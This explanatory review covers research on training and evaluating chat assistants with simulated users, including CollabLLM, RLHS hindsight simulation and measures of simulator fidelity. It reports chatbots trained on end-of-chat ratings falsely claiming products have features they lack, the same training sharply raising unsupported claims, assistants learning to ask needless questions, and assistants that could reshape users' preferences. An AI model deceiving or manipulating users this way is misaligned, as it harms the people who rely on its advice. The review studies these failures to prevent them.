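CollabLLM's simulated user is designed to be patient. It is GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play a user who provides details when the assistant asks for them. It may end the conversation only when it has reached its goal or decides that the assistant can't help. In the writing task, it can read the finished target article throughout, so it can always answer the assistant's questions.

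### From reward to training

Wu and colleagues first used the reward to build training conversations. At each turn, they had GPT-4o write several candidate replies and used rollouts to rank them. They kept the highest-ranked reply in the conversation, along with the simulated user's response to it. This produced 500 conversations for each of three tasks.

A small Llama model then learned from these conversations in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated the best replies. In DPO, the higher-ranked reply in each pair was "chosen" and the lower-ranked one "rejected", so in the example above only the order of 0.6 and 0.5 would matter, not the gap. The model also continued training online, taking part in new simulations and learning from rankings of its own replies.

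Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes replies more likely when they score better than expected and less likely when they score worse, and it limits how much each update can change the assistant. It uses the size of the reward, so a reply that leads to a much better conversation can influence training more than one that leads to a slightly better one.

The tests used the same kind of simulated user. The assistant had to help write a document, write a program or solve a difficult maths problem:

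| Measure | Original model | Original model, prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM, PPO | CollabLLM, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document: similarity to the target article (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Programming: pass rate, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths: correct answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, 0–100 (document / programming / maths) | 46 / 22 / 44 | 62 / 34 / 46 | 78 / 41 / 52 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
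| Thousands of tokens per conversation (same order) | 2.5 / 1.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 1.5 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 1.3 / 2.4 |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is the average of online DPO's relative gains of 5%, 18% and 32% over the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The largest amounts to eight more correct answers on 200 maths problems, and even the best version failed most of them. Interactivity rose much more, but the assistant had been trained on an interactivity score. The shorter conversations are more impressive, because asking more questions could easily have made them longer.

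The researchers varied the window on the document task to test whether looking ahead was responsible. Windows of one, two and three turns all did better than rewarding only the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included the token penalty and the judge's score. Longer windows generally helped, and they chose two turns as a compromise between quality and cost.

One of their programming examples shows how the window affects the scores. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words, but leaves several details open. Reply A is a complete program that makes several wrong assumptions, and reply B asks about the details. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates A higher. Both score zero on the task, because A's program is wrong and B contains no program. With a window of two or three turns, B scores clearly higher, because by then the user has answered and the assistant has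 written the right program.

The assistant also learned to ask when there was no need. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on programming and tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The paper describes its accuracy on clear questions as high, but it asked unnecessary questions almost three times as often as the original model.

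### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

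The paper reports that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. In the study, 56.9% of participants rated their document very good with CollabLLM, and 39.3% did with the original model. That gap is 17.6 percentage points, so the reported satisfaction gain may be a percentage-point difference in ratings of the document, not the conversation. The shares who rated their document at least good were close, at 91.4% with CollabLLM and 88.5% with the original model.

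Participants' ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while their ratings of CollabLLM rose. Some people said CollabLLM's questions made them think of things they hadn't considered, but one complained that it asked for information they had already given. The model that was only prompted to ask questions also drew a complaint about repetition, and people took longer with it than with either of the others.

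This is better evidence than any of the simulated results, but it can't show whether questions drive people away. Participants earned $10 for the conversation, had to complete at least eight exchanges, and were asked to engage thoughtfully, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Someone who would normally have closed the chat after the second question had a good reason to stay. The example with the impatient nurse depends on users leaving like that.

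The study also measured document writing, not decisions taken on advice. A writer can judge the finished document immediately. The nurse can judge whether the conversation was pleasant and the advice sounded sensible, but she would give her ratings before doing anything about the job.

### Scoring each turn

CollabLLM needs several rollouts to score one reply. In 2026, researchers proposed cheaper ways to give each turn its own reward.

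The method in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, ITPO for short, learns to divide up the final reward. It trains a copy of the assistant as a reward model that gives every turn a number, and the numbers for a conversation have to add up to a good prediction of its final result. A normalised version then converts them into shares:

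**reward for turn k = final reward × exp(number for turn k / η) / sum of exp(number / η) over all turns**

Here η controls how evenly the method divides the reward among the turns. With η = 1 and a final reward of 0.8, three turns with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η would give almost all of the reward to the turn with the highest number, and a very large η would divide it equally.

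The test closest to advice was a medical consultation, where the assistant questioned a simulated patient before making a diagnosis and a recommendation. With GRPO, giving every turn the same final reward produced a diagnosis score of 66.4, and dividing that reward among the turns raised the score to 71.7. Three human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations from the study. The normalised version agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with 58, but using a large judge on every turn would slow training.

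Other methods take the reward for each turn from the simulated user:

- *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing emotions, already updates the simulated user's emotional state and relationship with the assistant after every reply. Training reuses those changes as rewards, with no extra judge.
- *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next reaction as credit for the turn just before it, and combines this with a reward for completing the task.
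- Naous and colleagues, whose simulated user rates every reply, train the assistant to maximise the average rating across the conversation. They also cite work by Wan and others that adapts the reward for each turn to the particular user.

Rewarding immediate reactions can bring back the problem that rollouts were supposed to solve. A nurse who hears that two months of savings may be too little will probably feel worse, and she may rate the reply badly. If the rest of the conversation goes well, averaging over all turns or rewarding the final result can make up for the low rating. Whether the assistant learns to raise the subject then depends on how much weight the immediate reaction has relative to the later turns and the final result. With personalised rewards, the assistant could learn to raise the subject only with users who react calmly.

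In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the assistant runs its own simulation of the user. Before showing a draft, it predicts how the user would respond, and it revises the draft if it expects a complaint. During training, the simulated user also responds to the drafts the assistant discarded, and the assistant learns to predict those responses. This is only possible with a simulated user, because a real person can't react to a draft without seeing it.

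The reward is the task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort, which depends on the number of turns and message length. On maths problems, the assistant scored 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for one trained with the same reward but without drafting and prediction. The gains were about two points on programming and one point on writing.

At each turn, this assistant could ask a question, show a draft or submit its last draft as final. After training, questions made up 33% of its actions in writing, 3% in programming and none in maths, where the problem statement was already complete. When the researchers changed the training to keep questions frequent, the task score fell in all three areas. An assistant rewarded directly for asking questions, as CollabLLM partly is, wouldn't necessarily learn to ask fewer when they aren't needed.

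## How do the simulated consequences of advice become a reward?

A shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three, and only its chatbot can see the details. A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. The chatbot recommends B, saying it "still has an 8K resolution". The shopper buys it, pleased to have saved $428 compared with C.

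In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) include this conversation between a simulated shopper and a chatbot they had trained on ratings given at the end of the chat. When the chat ends, the shopper has every reason to give a high rating, but will want to return the television if it arrives and isn't 8K.

Satisfaction is how a person rates the advice, and benefit is how much better off the advice leaves them. A rating at the end of a chat is only an estimate of benefit, and it can be too low as well as too high. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o reported slightly lower well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later.

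### Rating the advice after the outcome

The obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later, and an early workshop version of *RLHS* analysed the effect of simply delaying feedback. Hindsight simulation avoids the wait, and the harm to real shoppers, by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome of the user's decision before asking for a rating. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) turns those ratings into training:

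1. **Interaction.** A simulated user talks to the assistant.
2. **Decision.** The simulated user chooses to buy A, B, C or nothing. It reasons in writing first, and the researchers then read its choice from the probabilities it gives the four options.
3. **Outcome.** A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the consequence, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
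4. **Rating.** The simulated user judges the assistant in the light of the outcome. For training, it visits two shops and picks the one whose service it prefers.
5. **Update.** The assistant learns from these preferences through DPO or PPO.

The comparison assistant also learned from a simulated user, but that user rated the service without seeing the outcome. Liang and colleagues call this condition RLHF, although a language model replaced the humans in both conditions.

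The evaluator can see some or all of the outcome. With partial hindsight, the shopper learns about the item they bought, as a real shopper would. With oracle hindsight, the shopper gets full information, including what they would have got from the items they passed over.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory starts when the conversation ends, at time k. The person then acts for N further steps, and the value of what happens is:

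**hindsight value of one course of events = sum, for t from k to k + N, of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)**

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the person does, and r is how good that is for someone with preferences θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less.

Let z be the person's state of mind when the chat ends, including whatever the assistant has led them to believe. EU(s, z) is the average hindsight value over everything that might follow if the world is in state s and the person walks away in state of mind z. Two ways of judging the advice then differ only in where s comes from:

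**foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the person's beliefs**

**expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs**

Suppose television B is worth 10 to the shopper if it has 8K and −10 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot's claim makes the shopper 95% sure that B has 8K. The world model isn't given the claim and estimates the chance at 30%.

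| What the chatbot says about B | Decision | Foresight value | Expected hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | Buy B | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 |
| The listing doesn't say | Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value teaches the chatbot to make the claim. Training on hindsight value teaches it to admit that it doesn't know.

### What the training did

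Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each option has a price and eight features. A feature can be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible profiles per category. The customer never sees the features and only sometimes sees the price, so they have to rely on the chatbot.

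The assistants were two small Llama models. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, made the decision, gave the feedback and served as the world model. Each assistant was trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on 1,200 scenarios.

The tests measured satisfaction and what the paper calls true utility, which compares the purchase with the customer's requirement and the available prices. It is highest for the cheapest item that has the required feature and negative for an item that lacks it. The results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a normalised scale, were:

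| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect satisfaction and harmful purchases. PPO, which raised the rating more than DPO, also did more harm. Satisfaction was much lower after hindsight training, though the paper describes it as still high. Some drop is natural, since an honest chatbot has to disappoint some customers. A company that compared these chatbots by their ratings at the end of the chat would still choose the most harmful one.

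*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), examined what a chatbot told people after it was trained on immediate feedback. When a listing didn't specify the feature the customer wanted, training raised the share of replies claiming that the item had it from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the listing said that the feature was absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The chatbot could still identify the facts nearly as well as before training, but it had mostly stopped reporting them.

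The effects also appeared outside shopping. On a general benchmark for made-up statements, where higher scores are better, a Llama 3 8B model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people in the US, 20 for each of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama 3 8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price, or make a decision. They rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the item. People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating.

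| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Their ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot then barely changed, while their ratings of the other fell by more than a point. People's initial ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with how well they had done, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

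This is the most persuasive evidence for the method, because the training used only simulated outcomes, while people made the decisions here. It also suggests that people mind honesty less than the simulated shoppers did, since hindsight training barely lowered first ratings. However, the large drop in simulation was with a different Llama model.

However, the study was very different from ordinary advice. The chatbot's replies were written in advance, the typical participant finished in under five minutes, and nobody paid for a television or had to live with one. An instruction sheet also told participants what to look for, and they could easily tell whether a television had the required resolution. The nurse has to work out what she wants from the job, and she may want something different by spring.

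### Can a wrong world model still reward deception?

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate for the method to work. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them. Using a small world model made the outcomes less accurate but lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports their argument.

The argument holds only if the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation, as Liang and colleagues suggest. If the prompt included the claim that B has 8K, the world model might well predict a sharp picture, and the false claim would be rewarded again.

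The advisor can still be rewarded because of an error it didn't cause. In the television example, suppose the world model puts the chance of 8K at 60% when the real chance is 30%. The hindsight value of the false claim becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is higher than the 0 for honesty. Even though the world model hasn't seen the conversation, training now rewards the lie because it gets the shopper to buy something the world model overrates.

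So the premise protects the prediction of what each action leads to, but not the choice of action. Both formulas show this gap, because z appears inside EU. It would be more accurate to say that errors in the world model are harmless as long as they don't change which action comes out best.

That condition is easy to meet in a shop where most of the answers are in a table, but much harder to meet for the nurse's spring. For instance, language models may tend to write hopeful stories about new jobs. An assistant trained on such stories would learn to get people to accept offers, which it could do by exaggerating the benefits.

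Keeping the conversation out also causes a problem in personal advice. The world model needs information about the nurse's savings and her mother to predict how her spring will go. In real life, she mentions these only in the chat, where her messages may also repeat things the assistant told her. In a simulation, the developer can avoid this problem by giving the world model the scenario written for the simulated nurse instead of the transcript. With logs of real conversations, there may be no such scenario.

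### The simulated decision

The simulated user's decision has to depend on the conversation, since advice that couldn't change a decision would be useless. But this means the assistant is trained on what influences the particular model that simulates the user. If that model follows advice too readily, even a perfect world model can't correct the mistake, because it predicts only what happens after the decision.

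*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) shows how much the right advice can depend on who receives it. The adviser advises another language model, so it can learn from the actual results of that model's actions. On research questions, one advised model gained most from being told to search for something specific, while the other gained more from being told to answer with the evidence it already had. An adviser trained with only one of them could easily learn to give the other the wrong advice.

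Liang and colleagues checked their simulated shopper against people. They took ten scenarios from the training set, had 30 people go through each one, and compared the majority's preferred shop with the model's. The preferred shops matched in all ten scenarios, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. If the true rate of agreement on shops were only 74%, all ten would still match about one time in 20.

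Comparing the simulator with the majority also hides the people who disagree. If 18 out of 30 people follow a piece of advice, a simulator that always follows it matches the majority but is wrong about the other 12. The check used scenarios from the training data, but any exploitation would show up in the replies the assistant learns to write later.

The evaluator's limited view can also cause it to miss bad advice, as in a failure the paper includes. A shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A has them and costs $950, B has them and costs $770, and it's unclear from the listing whether C does. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight says that only A qualifies. The shopper buys A and finds that the racks adjust. The world model made no mistake about A, but the shopper never learns that B also has adjustable racks, and so has no reason to complain about overpaying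 by $180.

Oracle hindsight would expose this. Nobody can give the real nurse that hindsight about her own life, but a simulation could at least show the evaluator two versions of her spring, one in which she followed the advice and one in which she didn't. The comparison matters because people credit advice for things that might have happened anyway. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had followed the chatbot's suggestions rated the suggestions' value about a point higher, out of five, than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large among those who had only talked about hobbies.

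### Late, uncertain and contested outcomes

Someone can find out that a new television is disappointing as soon as they switch it on, but finding out the same about a new job can take years. Liang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who looks only N steps ahead can miss at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two assistants, where γ is the discount factor. If each step is a week and γ is 0.99, an evaluator who sees three weeks can miss up to 96% of that difference, and one who sees a whole year can still miss up to 59%. These figures cover only what the evaluator misses by stopping early, and errors in the simulated weeks add to them.

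Luck is a problem even when the outcome arrives quickly. Suppose the assistant can tell the nurse to resign today or to wait until she has signed the new contract. Resigning today has a 90% chance of being worth 6 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, because the offer might fall through. On average, resigning is worth 0.4, while waiting is always worth 5. But if the evaluator sees one simulated outcome of each and picks the better one, resigning wins 90% of the comparisons, and the assistant learns to recommend it.

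The multiturn-aware reward averages the outcomes of several rollouts before comparing, which helps only if there are enough of them. With three outcomes for each option, resigning still wins 73% of the time, and it takes seven for waiting to win more often. The problem hardly matters for advice about televisions, but a lot of personal advice is about avoiding a small chance of something terrible.

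The hardest cases are when the advice changes what the person wants. Liang and colleagues' formulas use a single θ, so they assume that the person who judges the outcome has the same preferences as the person who asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and be glad of afterwards. An assistant that maximises his final, retrospective judgment would therefore convert him, even if it looks only one step ahead.

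A hindsight rating is a retrospective judgment of this kind. An assistant could persuade the nurse that two weekends a month with her mother is plenty. By spring she would sincerely agree and rate the advice highly, even if the idea would have appalled her when she first asked. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF has a similar flaw, since raters judge a reply after it may have already persuaded them. Looking further ahead can make this worse by giving the assistant time to change someone's mind, but it can also help by revealing harms that only appear later.

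Using the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows the assistant to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to having no assistant, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

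### Longer simulations and real follow-ups

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for decisions with complicated consequences, and they suggest simulations that adapt to the user and the situation. More recent simulators cover longer periods of a person's life. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) links a simulated person's actions to delayed outcomes in a shared world, where the person's goals and interests also change. *LifeSim* (2026) simulates a user's life over a long period to test personal assistants, but its benchmark focuses on common daily situations, with little coverage of high-stakes ones. Simulators like these could replace the single simulated outcome with a believable sequence of events, but they can't determine whether the nurse's judgment in spring should count for more than her judgment today.

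Other researchers ask people to predict the consequences of advice instead of simulating them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had raters rank pieces of advice twice, once by what the person seeking advice would most want to hear now and once by what would help them make progress. This is an easy way to separate comfort from expected benefit, but the second ranking still relies on foresight, so a rater who believes that B has 8K will expect the advice to help.

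The reward can also come from real users' behaviour. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several kinds of user behaviour at different times after a reply, instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can then see which behaviours an assistant increases and penalise the ones they don't want. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) combines quick feedback, such as whether a reply was relevant, with slower feedback, such as whether people come back to the service. But such behaviour doesn't necessarily show that the user benefited. The nurse might come back because the advice worked or because it went so badly that she needs more.

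*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. It ranks the possible training signals by how much effort they take. Signs of good advice in a single reply, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement, take the least. Models that predict how a conversation will turn out take more. Comparing whole conversations by the regret or clarity they led to takes the most, because somebody has to collect the outcomes over time. Hindsight simulation imitates this last signal with less effort.

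Anderson and colleagues also answer the objection that real outcomes are too noisy and private to train on. They accept that measurement is hard, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits the effects. They propose asking consenting people a few questions days or weeks later. They would use the answers first to evaluate assistants, and only later, where the answers prove valid, to train them.

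## Do simulated users talk and judge as people do?

Simulated users talk and judge only partly as people do. They are usually more polite than people, write more, volunteer more information and give higher ratings. Many can still tell a good assistant from a bad one, at least on average, so whether a simulated user is good enough depends on what a developer wants from it.

Fidelity is how closely a simulated user's behaviour matches that of the people it stands for. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between a result with simulated users and the corresponding result with people. Researchers measure fidelity with at least three tests, and a simulator can pass one and fail the others.

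### Messages, scores and rankings

The message test compares what simulated and real users write. The score test compares the results an assistant gets with each group, such as its success rate or average rating. The ranking test compares how the two groups rank several assistants.

Suppose people and two simulators rate three assistants out of ten:

| | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
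| Assistant A | 7.2 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Assistant B | 7.0 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Assistant C | 6.8 | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Simulator 1 overrates all three assistants by more than a point and a half but ranks them correctly. Simulator 2 is never off by more than 0.3 points, but it ranks the best assistant last. Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing among the assistants, while Simulator 2 would be less misleading for deciding whether any of them is good enough to release.

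Nothing in the table depends on how the simulators write. A simulated nurse could copy the real nurse's typing, down to the missing commas, and still give every assistant nine out of ten. Another could write stiff essays about her savings and her mother and might still get the same advice as the real nurse, because the essays contain the same facts.

### Maths lessons and blog posts

The most favourable evidence comes from Dou and colleagues, who applied all three tests to the same conversations. They paid 107 people to work with nine assistants on maths problems or documents such as emails and blog posts. After each of the 909 conversations, the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant, and another version of GPT-4o rated the assistant.

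When given only the task and an instruction to think first, GPT-4o imitated students poorly. Its messages averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people. The researchers therefore wrote a profile of each person, covering what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted (such as how often they asked for an explanation). Different parts of the profile helped in different tasks.

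The table below gives some of the results. The message test measures how far GPT-4o was from chance when it guessed which of two conversations involved the real user, so lower is better. The other columns are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when the simulator and people produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Simulator | Message test, points from chance | Individual conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
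|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no profile | 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths, interaction style | 14.5 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Maths, writing style and message length | 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Documents, no profile | 38.0 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 31.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Documents, interaction style and message length | 6.8 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The paper's main results are 0.77 and 0.70, in the column for groups. A group is one assistant's conversations at one level of difficulty, or about one type of document. Averaging over each group removes much of the noise and still leaves more values to compare than averaging over each of the nine assistants would.

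The simulators that were hardest to tell from people didn't give the most accurate ratings. In maths, the hardest to tell apart was the one with a writing style and a limit on length, but its correlation across groups was barely higher than with no profile. In document writing, the simulator with the full profile reached a correlation of 0.70 across groups but was still easy to spot, and one with a limit on message length and no profile had a similar correlation (0.71).

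Ratings of individual conversations were much harder to predict, partly because people rate differently from one another. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time, and in maths the figure was 56%. No simulator could match both people's ratings without knowing a lot about each of them.

The weak ranking of assistants in document writing has a similar explanation. People gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so the simulator had hardly any order to recover. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which reflects the size of the differences, was 0.93 with the full profile, presumably because one of the other two assistants was much worse than the rest. A simulator like this could help a developer rule out a bad assistant, but it would be little help in choosing among good ones.

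The simulated user can also be assessed separately from the model that rates the assistant. When GPT-4o rated conversations held by real people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 across groups in maths and 0.89 in document writing. When simulated users replaced the people as well, the correlation fell to 0.77 in maths and, more sharply, to 0.70 in document writing.

These are good results for less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. But GPT-4o wrote each student's profile, which listed the concepts the student understood, from the same conversation it then had to re-create. A developer testing an assistant on new people won't have this information. The profiles also did little to help the simulator reproduce which students ended up with the right answer, raising its score from 0.61 to 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

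Naous and colleagues found a similar difference between writing and rating when they compared their largest trained simulator with Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to play the user. The trained simulator's messages were closer to people's in features such as vocabulary and sentence structure (0.85 against 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match), but its ratings correlated slightly less well with the reference ratings (0.45 against 0.49). The rating comparison favored Gemini because it had also produced the reference ratings.

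### 451 people play the customer

Simulated users do worse in customer service, where they have to follow precise instructions about orders and flights. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people living in the US play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customers instead. GPT-5.2 was the assistant for both the people and the models.

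The researchers summarise each model's fidelity in the User-Sim Index (USI), an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

**USI = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + outcomes + ratings) / 6**

The first four scores cover the user's messages. Style includes length and politeness, and information is how much the user reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt. Reaction to errors covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. For each habit, a program counts how often it occurs and compares the two rates:

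**similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate / (simulated rate + human rate)**

GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7.

The outcome score measures how closely the assistant's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers divide the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. This average is the calibration error, and the outcome score is 100 minus the error in percentage points. The rating score is 100 minus the average difference between the model's and the participants' answers to the same survey about the same conversations.

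Some of the results were:

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcomes | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
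| HumanLM, opinion version | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

People score 92.7 instead of 100 because different groups of people also behave differently. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored almost 17 points lower than people. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. However, OpenAI's stronger models tended to score higher than its weaker ones.

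Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the least human writing styles of the 31 models. But the assistant's success rates with it were as close to those with human users as the rates for different groups of people were to each other, so a developer who checked only success rates would think it an excellent simulator.

Most of the general models made the assistant's job too easy. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied "Sure!", gave both details in a full sentence, and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight. When the assistant pulled up the wrong booking in another task, the participant typed "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do. Overall, the assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks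 with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulators also rated the assistant more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, whose rating score was close to the average, overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It was rating conversations that people had had, so easier conversations can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that tedious exchanges annoyed the people who took part in them, while GPT-5.1 only read them. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

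Replacing the judge with τ-bench's automatic check still leaves disagreement with people's judgments. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes.

The assistant's success rate was below the human baseline with all four simulators trained to imitate users or other people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions, rather than to their being realistically difficult users, and the simulators' low USI scores support that explanation. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also used almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message as people did, so it wasn't simply a vaguer customer. This is a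 reason for caution about GPT-4o's lower maths and programming scores with UserLM-8b, which could come from a more realistic user or a less competent one.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the behaviour with a better prompt. On 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and get frustrated when the assistant made mistakes. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This suggests that a list of human habits makes a model exaggerate some and ignore others, though the test covered only one prompt and 50 tasks.

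The ranking of simulators stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the test on five of them with a different assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A bigger weakness is that the people were also playing a role, and none of them was really missing a flight. GPT-5 also removed conversations in which the participant hadn't made a reasonable effort. This is sensible in a paid study, but real customers don't always make an effort, so the gap between simulated and real users may be even wider in ordinary use.

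The index also compares averages, so a simulator could match the average rate of politeness by making every customer slightly polite, even though some real people say "please" in every message and others never do.

### One simulator, many kinds of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied these differences between people using the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the US, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

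They first varied the simulator. The assistant completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

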